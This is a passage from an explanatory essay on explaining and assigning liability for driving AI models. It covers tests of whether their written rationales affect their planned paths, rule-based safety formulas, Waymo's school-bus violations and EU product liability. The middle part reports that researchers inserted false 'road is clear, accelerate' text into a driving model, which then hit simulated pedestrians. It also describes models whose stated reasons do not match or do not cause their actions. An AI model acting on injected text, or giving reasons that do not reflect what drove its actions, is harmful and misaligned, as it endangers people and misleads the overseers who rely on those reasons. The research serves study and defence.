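The researchers put the questions to ten driving models and three general-purpose models. The best score was 70.6%, by a general-purpose model, and four of the 13 models scored below the 45.8% that guessing would give. The low scores may slightly understate the models' knowledge, because they counted unreadable answers as wrong and some models tended to answer "no" whatever the question.

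Models that answered the questions well did not plan better paths. The correlation between a model's score and the error in its paths was −0.1, which is practically zero. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. Comparing models can't show whether a model's words affect its own path, so Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning.

For this test they used a single scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. They gave each model five false rationales in turn. One was about a pedestrian approaching the crossing, another about a red light and an emergency stop, and the others called for speeding up, turning left and turning right. They also hid the images, the car's past motion, or both.

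| What the model still had | OpenREAD | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and past motion | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect |
| Past motion only | Some effect | No effect |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect |

Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is "ornamental" in these two models. The pattern makes sense for OpenREAD, since the words mattered only when the model had no images. The result for Alpamayo-1.5 is harder to explain. With the images and the motion hidden, the decoder had little left to use except the text, yet the five rationales still produced the same path. Perhaps the decoder does not use the text, or perhaps the replacement text never reached it, and one scene is not enough to tell which.

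### Where the larger study disagrees

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, published a larger test in October 2026. They ran Alpamayo-1.5 and its predecessor Alpamayo-R1 on 349 recorded driving events, ORION on 799 scenes from another collection, and AutoVLA on both. The table shows how many metres each change moved the path on average, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. AutoVLA's figures are for the 349 events.

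| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blacked out | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to any change in its meaning. They apparently need some text in that position, but its content matters much less. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted more to changes in meaning, and every such change moved its path noticeably, by up to 19.5% of the effect of blacking out the cameras.

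This contradicts the finding that Alpamayo-1.5 ignores its text. The larger study is more convincing because it covers hundreds of events, repeats each run three times and controls for wording. An average shift of 0.64 metres would also be easy to miss in a plot of one scene. But in both studies, the images mattered far more than the words.

The first row of the table weakens the case for using Alpamayo-1.5's sentences as explanations. Deleting the sentence left the planned path much the same, moving it hardly more than rewording the sentence did. A false sentence can shift the path, but when the sentence agrees with the images, as one hopes it usually does, it may have very little effect.

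For every model except ORION, Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that the model had given as reasons, in about 100 to 160 cases per model. The new sentences no longer mentioned the erased objects, which suggests that the models had not simply made them up. But the new path did not always fit the new sentence. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 gave a stopped truck on the left as its reason for edging right. With the truck erased, the new sentence described edging left to avoid a different vehicle, but the path stayed roughly the same.

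Finally, they checked whether the models drove in the direction given in their text. AutoVLA did so in 187 of the 202 scenes where its text specified left or right. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The two Alpamayo figures may be too low, because the researchers judged direction by whether the car ended up to the left or right of the line it was initially heading along. A car that edged left within its lane on a right-hand bend would still count as going right.

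AutoVLA's text, by contrast, usually matches its direction, but rewriting the text barely changes the path. The model probably derives both the text and the path from the same images. A company could check thousands of AutoVLA's sentences against its paths, find that they nearly always agree, and wrongly conclude that the sentences explain the driving.

### A false "road is clear"

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found the same problem in ORION. They compared the models' stated intentions with their driving in a simulator, and ORION's intentions matched its driving better overall than Alpamayo-1.5's did. They then took a text that made ORION plan a shorter path and shuffled its words into nonsense, which had the same effect. Replacing the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated, shortened the path almost twice as much. The text evidently affects ORION's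 driving through something other than its meaning.

Alpamayo-1.5's plans changed with the meaning of the sentences researchers inserted. On an empty road, a false sentence about a pedestrian or a stopped car made it plan to brake, and one about accelerating made it plan to speed up. When the researchers kept inserting the sentence about a stopped car, the simulated vehicle travelled 20 metres less in six seconds than it did without the insertions.

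They then put real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text telling the model that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. Without this text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The model always stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane, apparently because that obstacle was too conspicuous for the text to matter.

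Nguyen and colleagues caution that the size of these effects is probably an upper limit. Alpamayo learned from real roads, so the simulator's images may have been unfamiliar enough to make it rely more on text. The direction of the effects still agrees with the KAIST results.

The crashes show that a faithful explanation can be dangerous, because if the words guide the car, a mistake in them can kill someone. A car that stops for a pedestrian whatever its sentence contains is safer in that situation, but the sentence doesn't explain why it stopped. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false statements before they reach the decoder, or limiting how far the text can influence decisions that affect safety. With such a limit, the sentence would no longer fully explain the car's path in the situations that lead to crashes.

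### Rewarding consistent reasoning

The weak link between words and path may result from how companies have trained these models so far, so different training could strengthen it. NVIDIA already rewards its models when their path matches their stated decision, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this training improved the match by 37%. Nguyen and colleagues found that text had three to five times more effect on Alpamayo-1.5, which had been through such training, than on the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which had not. They credit the training, although Alpamayo-1.5 also learned from more data.

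A driving model's path can fit its stated decision even if its reasons for the decision are wrong, so Foutter and colleagues, in a study from July 2026, wanted to reward more than a match between the two. Their model describes the scene, gives a justification, states a decision and then plans a path. A second network, called Pinocchio, checks five kinds of consistency, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path fits the justification. It learned from examples that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. The researchers then trained the driving model on about 100,000 American scenes, rewarding it both for accurate paths and for passing Pinocchio's checks.

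They compared it with versions trained on other rewards, using about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Reward | All five links consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reasoning that resembles an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio's consistency was 18 percentage points higher than that of a model rewarded only for accurate paths, and its path error was about 4% larger. That seems a small loss of accuracy for the gain in consistency. However, Pinocchio was only about four points more consistent than the version that imitated expert reasoning, and nearly two in five of its outputs still failed at least one check. Gemini also judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned what Gemini rates as consistent.

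Foutter and colleagues hoped that consistent reasoning would help most with rare dangers. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded with a suitable path in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. Both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes, and the gap between them is only about two scenes, which is too few to establish a difference.

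They also acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks and still calculate its path without using the text. A model rewarded for consistency can learn either to follow its sentence or to write one that fits the path it would have taken anyway. Both kinds of model would get the same score from Pinocchio. To tell them apart, someone has to replace the sentence and see whether the path changes.

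Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding consistency can do harm. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on their questions than the general-purpose model they paired it with. OpenREAD, whose developers rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, lost only 2.3 points. A reward for matching the path may teach a model to give reasons for ordinary driving and to forget the rest. They base this guess on three models with different rewards, and no one has yet retrained the same model both ways to check it.

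### The sentence as evidence after a crash

Suppose a car with such a model hits a cyclist at night, and the last sentence in its log is "Keep lane because the road ahead is clear." The company's lawyers might offer this as proof that the network failed to detect her, while her family's lawyers might use it to show that the car was dangerously wrong about the road. Both sides would be assuming that the sentence explains why the car took the path it did.

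In Tempe, investigators could rely on the logged labels because the planner used them. A sentence from Alpamayo is much easier to read, but nothing guarantees that the model used it to decide how to drive.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo-1.5 in scenes reconstructed from real drives. In 50 of them, the sentence was unreliable, usually because it made a claim about the scene that the images did not support. Of the 100 reliable sentences, 26 did not match the path. So only 74 outputs, about half, had a reliable sentence and a path that matched it. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the share may be higher in everyday traffic. Sentences about keeping to the lane were mostly reliable, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes were. Crashes often involve unusual situations, where the sentences may well be less reliable too.

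A sentence that mentions the victim can also mislead a court. In one scene to which Foutter and colleagues had added a cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 generated a plan to yield to the hazard, but its path had the car steer without slowing down. A jury might conclude from such a log that the car "knew" about the cyclist and carried on. The log would show at most that information about the cyclist reached the part of the model that generates text, not whether it also reached the decoder. The Key Largo case raised a similar question about which program had received the data about the parked Tahoe.

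An investigator with access to the model can test whether the sentence affected the crash by replaying the recording and replacing "the road ahead is clear" with a sentence about a cyclist. If the car then stops, the false sentence may have contributed to the crash, and she can look for the reason the model produced it. If the car still doesn't stop, correcting the sentence would not have saved the cyclist, and the fault probably lies elsewhere. She should also erase the cyclist from the images. If the model changes neither its sentence nor its path, it was probably not responding to the cyclist.

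The investigator needs more than the images and the weights to replay the crash exactly, because these models choose their words partly at random and the decoder starts from random numbers. The same recording can therefore produce a different sentence and a different path. NVIDIA's example code fixes the seed, the starting point for the random numbers, to make its results repeatable. A company that wants to be able to explain its crashes should also record the seed, or save the exact text and random numbers that the car used.

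She should also ask which model wrote the sentence. NVIDIA proposes using Alpamayo 2 Super to train smaller models that can run inside a car. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that a faster model trained this way may drive just as well but lose the link between its reasoning and its actions. NVIDIA also offers the large model as a way to label training data by writing reasons for recorded clips. By default, it has access to the path the car went on to take. If a company used it after a crash, it would produce a fluent explanation, even though it had not been driving and already had access to the car's path.

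The sentences are weak evidence of why a car acted, but they can be good evidence of what a company should have noticed. Among the reliable sentences that Yu and colleagues studied, 7 of the 26 paths that didn't match their sentence were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog or darkness to the camera images, Alpamayo-R1's path shifted about five times as much if its sentence changed as it did if the sentence stayed the same. The bad images may have caused both changes, but a changed sentence can still be a useful warning.

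A company could therefore compare sentences with paths across its whole fleet and investigate the mismatches. Yu and colleagues built an automatic check like this, but it raised many false alarms and could not catch unsafe paths that matched their sentences, so it would not be enough to keep a car safe. Still, if the company's logs contained hundreds of sentences about yielding to cyclists next to paths that did not slow down, its managers would have had a readable warning long before the crash. They could not excuse themselves by saying that no one can read the weights.

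## Written rules around a learned driver, from a safe-distance formula to the school-bus law

A company that can't read its driving network can still write down what the car must never do and check every planned path against those rules. If a path breaks a rule, the car brakes or stays where it is, regardless of why the network proposed that path. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a well-known set of such rules in 2017, including a formula for the distance a car should keep from the one in front. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly broken a rule that has no formula, the law requiring them to stop for a school bus and stay stopped.

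### The duty of care as a formula

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted rules that people could read because "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason".

RSS starts from the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, which is too vague for a computer. A car also can't guard against everything. If it is surrounded by traffic on a motorway and a neighbouring car swerves into it, it has nowhere to go. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never *causes* a crash. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and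 avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

For the first of these, RSS defines a minimum safe distance between a car and the one in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | The most the rear car may accelerate during the response time | 3 m/s² |
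| b | The least the rear car must brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | The hardest the front car is assumed to brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, if it is speeding up as much as it may. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the braking distance of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. In the example,

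d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 14.1 ≈ 54 metres

When the gap is shorter than this, the situation counts as dangerous. The rear car then has half a second to respond, after which it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes proving the same result with a theorem prover, a program that checks every logical step, and then translating the model into Python so that the proof also covers the code. No one can yet give a comparable proof for a large driving network.

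### Blame without the weights

RSS assigns responsibility by looking at the moment when the situation became dangerous. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. If they were already in the same lane and the gap between them shrank, the rear car had to brake. If they were already close lengthwise and one of them moved sideways towards the other, that car had to stop moving sideways. A car that did not respond as required is responsible for the crash.

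Different cars can therefore be responsible for two crashes that cause the same damage. If car A hits the back of car B after following 30 metres behind it at the speeds in the example, A is responsible. But if B had just swerved in from the next lane, B is responsible, unless A could have safely avoided the crash and did not try.

An investigator needs the cars' positions and speeds to reach this verdict, but not the weights of any network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intended this, and their definitions apply however a company builds its car. But the verdict identifies only the car at fault. If a driverless car followed too closely, someone still has to find out whether an engineer made a coding mistake, the sensors supplied a wrong speed, or a manager chose a lenient value for the braking.

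### A correct rule with a wrong speed

The formula needs the speed of the front car, and in a self-driving car that number usually depends on a trained network. Suppose the network reads 20 m/s when the true speed is 15. The last term grows from 14.1 to 25 metres, and the required gap falls to

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

The software now accepts a gap that is 11 metres too short. If the front car brakes as hard as the formula allows and the rear car does only the minimum the formula requires, the rear car hits it at about 9 m/s (21 mph). The rear car might still stop in time by braking harder. If it doesn't, its log could show that it had kept the required distance until the front car braked. The wrong speed, like the labels in the Tempe log, would be easy to read, but nothing in the log would show why the network had produced it.

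Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were aware of this problem. Their proof covers planning, and they treat sensing errors separately. They want at least two independent systems to detect every object, so that a company can test each one on recorded data. If each system misses one car in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same car only once in 100 million. However, heavy rain or an unusual vehicle may make both fail at once, and then the true figure is much worse. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, cites later work on a version that accounts for uncertain perception. A cautious engineer could also subtract a margin from the measured speed, but the car would then have to keep a longer gap.

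### Who chooses the numbers

The safe distance depends heavily on the values that people put into the formula. Here each row changes one value in the original example.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 54 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 74 m |
| Rear car must brake at 6 m/s² or more | 35 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68 m |

A company can shorten the gap by 19 metres by promising that its cars will brake harder. That promise may be reasonable on a dry road and dangerous on ice. At the other extreme, a car that assumes the one in front could stop instantly has to treat all traffic as if it were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They argue that regulators should set the values, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another.

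So far this has only partly happened. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake, but doesn't set the values. In practice, the company usually decides how much risk its cars take. Responsibility is at least easier to assign, because someone had to choose 4 or 6 m/s² and can be asked why.

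*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, although the difference depends on what a particular society accepts. A merge that is normal in Rome may seem outrageous in Oslo. The paper also objects that RSS describes the motion of cars in equations but does not state its rules in a formal logic, so no one can derive their consequences. It supplies the missing logic, one of obligations and permissions. Both criticisms are fair, but neither affects the following-distance rule much. Wrong inputs seem to me a more serious problem for that rule.

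### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In Texas, as in other American states, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A child hidden by the bus may be about to cross the road.

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. The car had come from a side street and stopped beside the bus. It then steered around the front, close to children getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo said that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach and that it had kept a safe distance from the children (ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving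 cars behave around school buses?*). By this account, the car had the correct rule for school buses but could not see the signals that trigger it.

In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year. The school district, Austin ISD, complained in a letter to Waymo that five of them had happened after 5 November, when the company had assured it that software updates were in place. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed the updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

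Waymo installed the main update in stages between 5 and 17 November, so some of the cars in those five cases may not have had it yet. The cases suggest that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they don't prove that the update failed.

### Two good rules in conflict

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025. A robotaxi recall can consist entirely of a software update, and all 3,067 affected cars had already received the update. The fullest public account of the fault is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in.

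Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. A later update gave waiting for the bus priority over keeping out of its way.

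"Don't block a bus" and "stay stopped for a school bus" are both good rules. They conflict only if the bus driver wants to move, and a driver with the stop arm out normally doesn't. The fault was similar to the wrong speed in the RSS example, because the car applied a sensible rule to a wrong prediction and did something dangerous as a result.

What caused the software's error is not public, and Waymo left the form's field for describing the cause blank. Waymo has explained which judgement was wrong, but not why the new prediction method reached it, or whether the error was in a trained network or in ordinary code. Networks are typically used for prediction, so a network is more likely.

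In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo a week before the recall, NHTSA asked for a brief explanation of the car's decision in each incident and for video showing the car's planned path alongside the predicted paths of other road users. If this did not make the behaviour understandable, Waymo was to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. Waymo's cars produce labelled objects as an intermediate step, so the company should be able to supply much of this.

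### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

On the morning of 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after the update, an empty Waymo car was driving along East Oltorf Street in Austin when a school bus stopped on the other side of the road to pick up students. The NTSB, which also investigated the Tempe crash, describes what happened next in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

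The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then contacted remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere give a driverless car information or advice but do not steer it. The car's message was "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. No one was hurt. In another case later that month, after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote worker called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

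This exchange is far easier to read than a table of weights. It shows that the car had stopped, lacked some piece of information, and got the wrong answer from a person. It doesn't show why the software needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight, or whether the car's cameras had detected the stop arms. If they had, the software followed a one-word answer from Michigan despite that detection.

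The worker made a mistake and may deserve some blame for it. How much depends on what the worker could see and how long they had to answer, and the preliminary account covers neither. Waymo wrote the question, trained the staff and decided that a single "No" was enough to send the car past a bus. Blaming only the worker would overlook those decisions and make the worker what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Unlike Vasquez in Tempe, the worker was not watching the road until the car sent a request for help.

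Waymo also had reason to think about this kind of failure. In the first question of its 3 December letter, NHTSA asked what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses, and what criteria a car or a remote worker uses to decide that the car may proceed. Waymo received the letter more than five weeks before the incident, though its reply was not due until 20 January.

Five other vehicles illegally passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. People were probably driving them. This doesn't excuse Waymo, but it is relevant to whether children would be safer if its cars were off the road.

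### Did the update work?

More violations followed in Austin, and the district had counted 23 by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The NTSB is investigating these as well, and as of September 2026 it had not determined a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the update was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A recall query is a set of questions, not a finding, but it can lead to another recall.

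Most incidents came after the software update, but this alone doesn't show that the update failed. The faulty behaviour lasted about eight weeks before the update was complete, and the period since then has been much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 25 in the next 25 weeks of school. Most would have come after the update, yet the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to one. The real totals are confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

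The later incidents may also have other causes. The update was meant to stop cars from driving on when their software classified them as being in the way. Even if it did this perfectly, it might not have prevented the incident of 12 January, in which the car drove on after a wrong answer.

Waymo's claim about citations has a similar weakness. A citation requires someone to notice and report the violation, and not every bus has a camera. The schools were also closed for part of the time since March. Waymo could make a stronger case by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have met and how many they have passed.

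### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's main reply to its critics is that its cars crash far less than human drivers do. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. He added that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses too. NPR reported that independent analyses supported the general claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo also stressed that no one had been injured in the school-bus incidents.

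The record is a good reason not to ban the cars, since more pedestrians would probably be hurt if human drivers replaced them. But an average over all driving, like the overall fidelity of an extracted rule, can hide a serious weakness in one situation. Stopped school buses make up a tiny part of all driving, so a car could pass every one illegally for months before its crash rate visibly changed.

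The claim about school buses is more relevant, but Peña made it before the incident in January, and Waymo has not published the figures behind it. On 2 December, before Waymo decided on the recall, its safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. This comparison helps in judging how much danger the cars add, but not whether they may break the law, since a human driver who passes a bus is not excused because others do it more often.

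### Repairing a rule and repairing a learned behaviour

An engineer who changes a written rule can often calculate the consequences. If she raises the minimum braking in RSS from 4 to 6 m/s², she can compute the new safe distance for any pair of speeds, and the proof still holds as long as the car can brake that hard.

When a company retrains a network, it has no such calculation, and correcting one situation may cause an error in another, as in the three-unit braking network. Waymo's August 2025 release seems to be a real example of a related problem. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users. The change was presumably an improvement in most situations, but it made an old, previously harmless feature dangerous. Engineers have to find such effects by testing.

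Testing can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 1,000. The chance that it makes no mistake in n encounters is

P = 0.999ⁿ

which is 95% for 50 encounters, 37% for 1,000 and 5% for 3,000. In December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Afterwards there were "another two or three violations", a district official told School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Such a session can reveal a gross error or help engineers collect examples of different light patterns, but it can't show that a rare one has gone.

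Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made the same argument against relying on test miles in general. Human drivers cause roughly one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software. The argument is strongest for deaths because they are rare. Waymo's cars meet thousands of stopped school buses every week, so the company could measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 fairly well within a few weeks. But without a supervisor in each car, failures during the test could endanger children.

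A company can also add a written rule on top of the network, such as "never pass a school bus while its stop arm is out". An engineer can read this rule and prove that the planner obeys it, but not that the perception network will detect every stop arm, including one that is bent, dirty or hidden behind a lorry. A strict rule may also cause the car to block the street until someone helps it, if the network mistakes a parked bus for one that is loading. Waymo presumably uses remote workers partly for such cases, and in January one of them gave the wrong answer.

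Restricting where and when the cars drive does not depend on the network, and Waymo has done it in response to other faults. When its cars drove into standing water on fast roads, the company tightened its weather limits while it worked on the software, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). When they entered closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving, according to a second NHTSA notice. It could also have kept its cars away from Austin's school routes for a few hours a day, and the school district had asked for almost exactly this.

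Waymo may have had reasons to refuse, since people who would have taken a robotaxi at those hours might have driven themselves, and human drivers pass stopped school buses too. But by then Waymo knew its cars had passed stopped buses at least a dozen times, and it could not be sure the update would prevent another case. If one of its cars had hit a child that winter, Waymo would have had to explain why it had not kept the car off that street.

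## Laws that assign liability without reading the network

A legislature can settle who pays for a driverless car's mistakes by letting courts presume the car was defective when proving it would be too difficult, or by naming in advance the company or person responsible for the car's driving. Unreadable weights are harder to work around under data-protection law, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

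### Software as a product

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Its original text covered products only from 10 December, which would have left those first sold on 9 December under neither law. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

Like the Florida rules in the Key Largo case, the directive imposes strict liability. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm.

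The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) expressly counts software as a product, which the 1985 directive had left in doubt. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, whether they run inside the product or in the cloud, and a company that develops one counts as a manufacturer. If a car maker buys a defective driving network from another company, the victim can claim the full amount from either. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a car maker that builds it into its cars is still liable for it. A robotaxi company that never sells its cars is also covered, because the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use.

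A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the victim expected. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration. A company in Tesla's position would therefore find it harder to rely on its owner's manual.

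Matthias doubted that anyone could fairly answer for a lift that goes on learning after its sale. For liability, the EU decided otherwise. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control, and a product counts as within its control for as long as it can send updates. The maker of Matthias's lift would have to pay for an injury, whether or not it deserved any blame. (It would owe the executive nothing for his missed meeting, since the directive covers injuries, property and data but not purely financial losses.)

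### An injured cyclist in court

Suppose in 2028 a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane at dusk and hits a cyclist, Marta, who breaks her hip. The company that runs the taxi also built it and put it into service in 2027. A bystander's video shows the car turning without slowing down, but Marta doesn't know why it did so.

Marta first has to make her claim plausible, and the video and her hospital records would probably be enough. The court then orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. She would want the car's recording, the results of tests with cyclists at dusk, and reports of similar incidents. The court can require the company to present the evidence in a form easy to understand. The company may also have to create new documents by compiling or sorting what it already has.

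It is less clear that this duty extends to new experiments, such as replaying the recording with a light added to the bicycle. Marta may need those most, so her lawyer should also ask for access to the network. The company will probably object that the weights are a trade secret. The court must consider this, but it can limit who sees the evidence instead of refusing the request.

If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the car was defective. The judge in the Key Largo case did not go that far, because she was not persuaded that Tesla had withheld the crash data deliberately. The directive does not mention intent, so a company that overlooked a file on its own servers might still face the presumption.

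Marta has several other ways to reach a presumption.

| What Marta shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use | Defect |
| The car was defective, and her injury is typical of that defect | Causal link |
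| Proof is excessively difficult despite the disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Defect, causal link or both |

A missing log can count as a breach of a safety rule if the law required the car to keep one. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A car that drives through a red light in clear weather might qualify too, but a misjudged turn at dusk is less obvious.

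Marta would therefore probably rely on the last row. The preamble lists machine learning among the things that make a case complex. It also mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". She has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove it or explain which characteristics of the network make it so. Doing either would require her to understand the network.

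She still has to show that a defect is likely. Suppose the company's tests show that its cars fail to give way to one cyclist in 20,000 by day and one in 900 at dusk. When her expert replays the recording, the network again outputs a path that turns without stopping, which rules out a fault in the brakes. No one can say what in the weights produced that path. But a car that fails about 22 times as often at dusk as by day may well be less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the replay connects this weakness to her crash. A court could reasonably find both the defect and the causal link likely.

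This is a lower standard than usual, since many European courts normally require a high degree of probability. It may be lower than it looks. If there is a 60% chance that the car was defective and, assuming it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the crash, each step is likely on its own. But the chance that a defect caused the crash is only

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

A court that considers defect and causation separately could presume both and hold the company liable, although a defect probably did not cause the injury. Courts already have this problem when they decide each element of a claim on the balance of probabilities, but the presumptions make it more likely to matter.

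### What the company could reply

The company may rebut any of the presumptions, and could start with the car's stopping distance. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 5 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If the recording shows that Marta swerved into the car's path 4 metres ahead, no car could have avoided her. However, a car that braked at once would have hit her at about 13 km/h, so she could still argue that the failure to brake made her injury worse.

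The company might also argue that its cars are safe enough because they injure fewer cyclists than human drivers do. The directive leaves open whether the public may expect a driverless taxi to match an average driver, a careful one or the best competing system. If an update in 2029 makes the cars better at dusk, the directive does not treat this alone as proof that the earlier version was defective.

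The court may reduce Marta's compensation if she was riding without lights, but not because someone else was at fault, such as a van driver who blocked the car's view. In Key Largo, Tesla had to pay only its 33% share of the compensation. Under the EU rule, a liable manufacturer would owe the victims the whole amount and could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

Finally, the company might argue that no one could have found the flaw because no one can read the weights. The directive's *development-risk defence* covers defects that no one could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what this company knew. Unreadable weights should rarely be enough for the defence to succeed, because a company can discover that its cars miss cyclists at dusk by testing them at dusk. The defence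 is more likely to succeed if a strange reflection confused the network in a way that no known test would have revealed.

Published research on driving networks, such as Motzkus and Bernhard's study, makes the defence harder to use. The preamble refers to the whole period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, so a method published after the taxi entered service might also count against the company.

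### An uneven start

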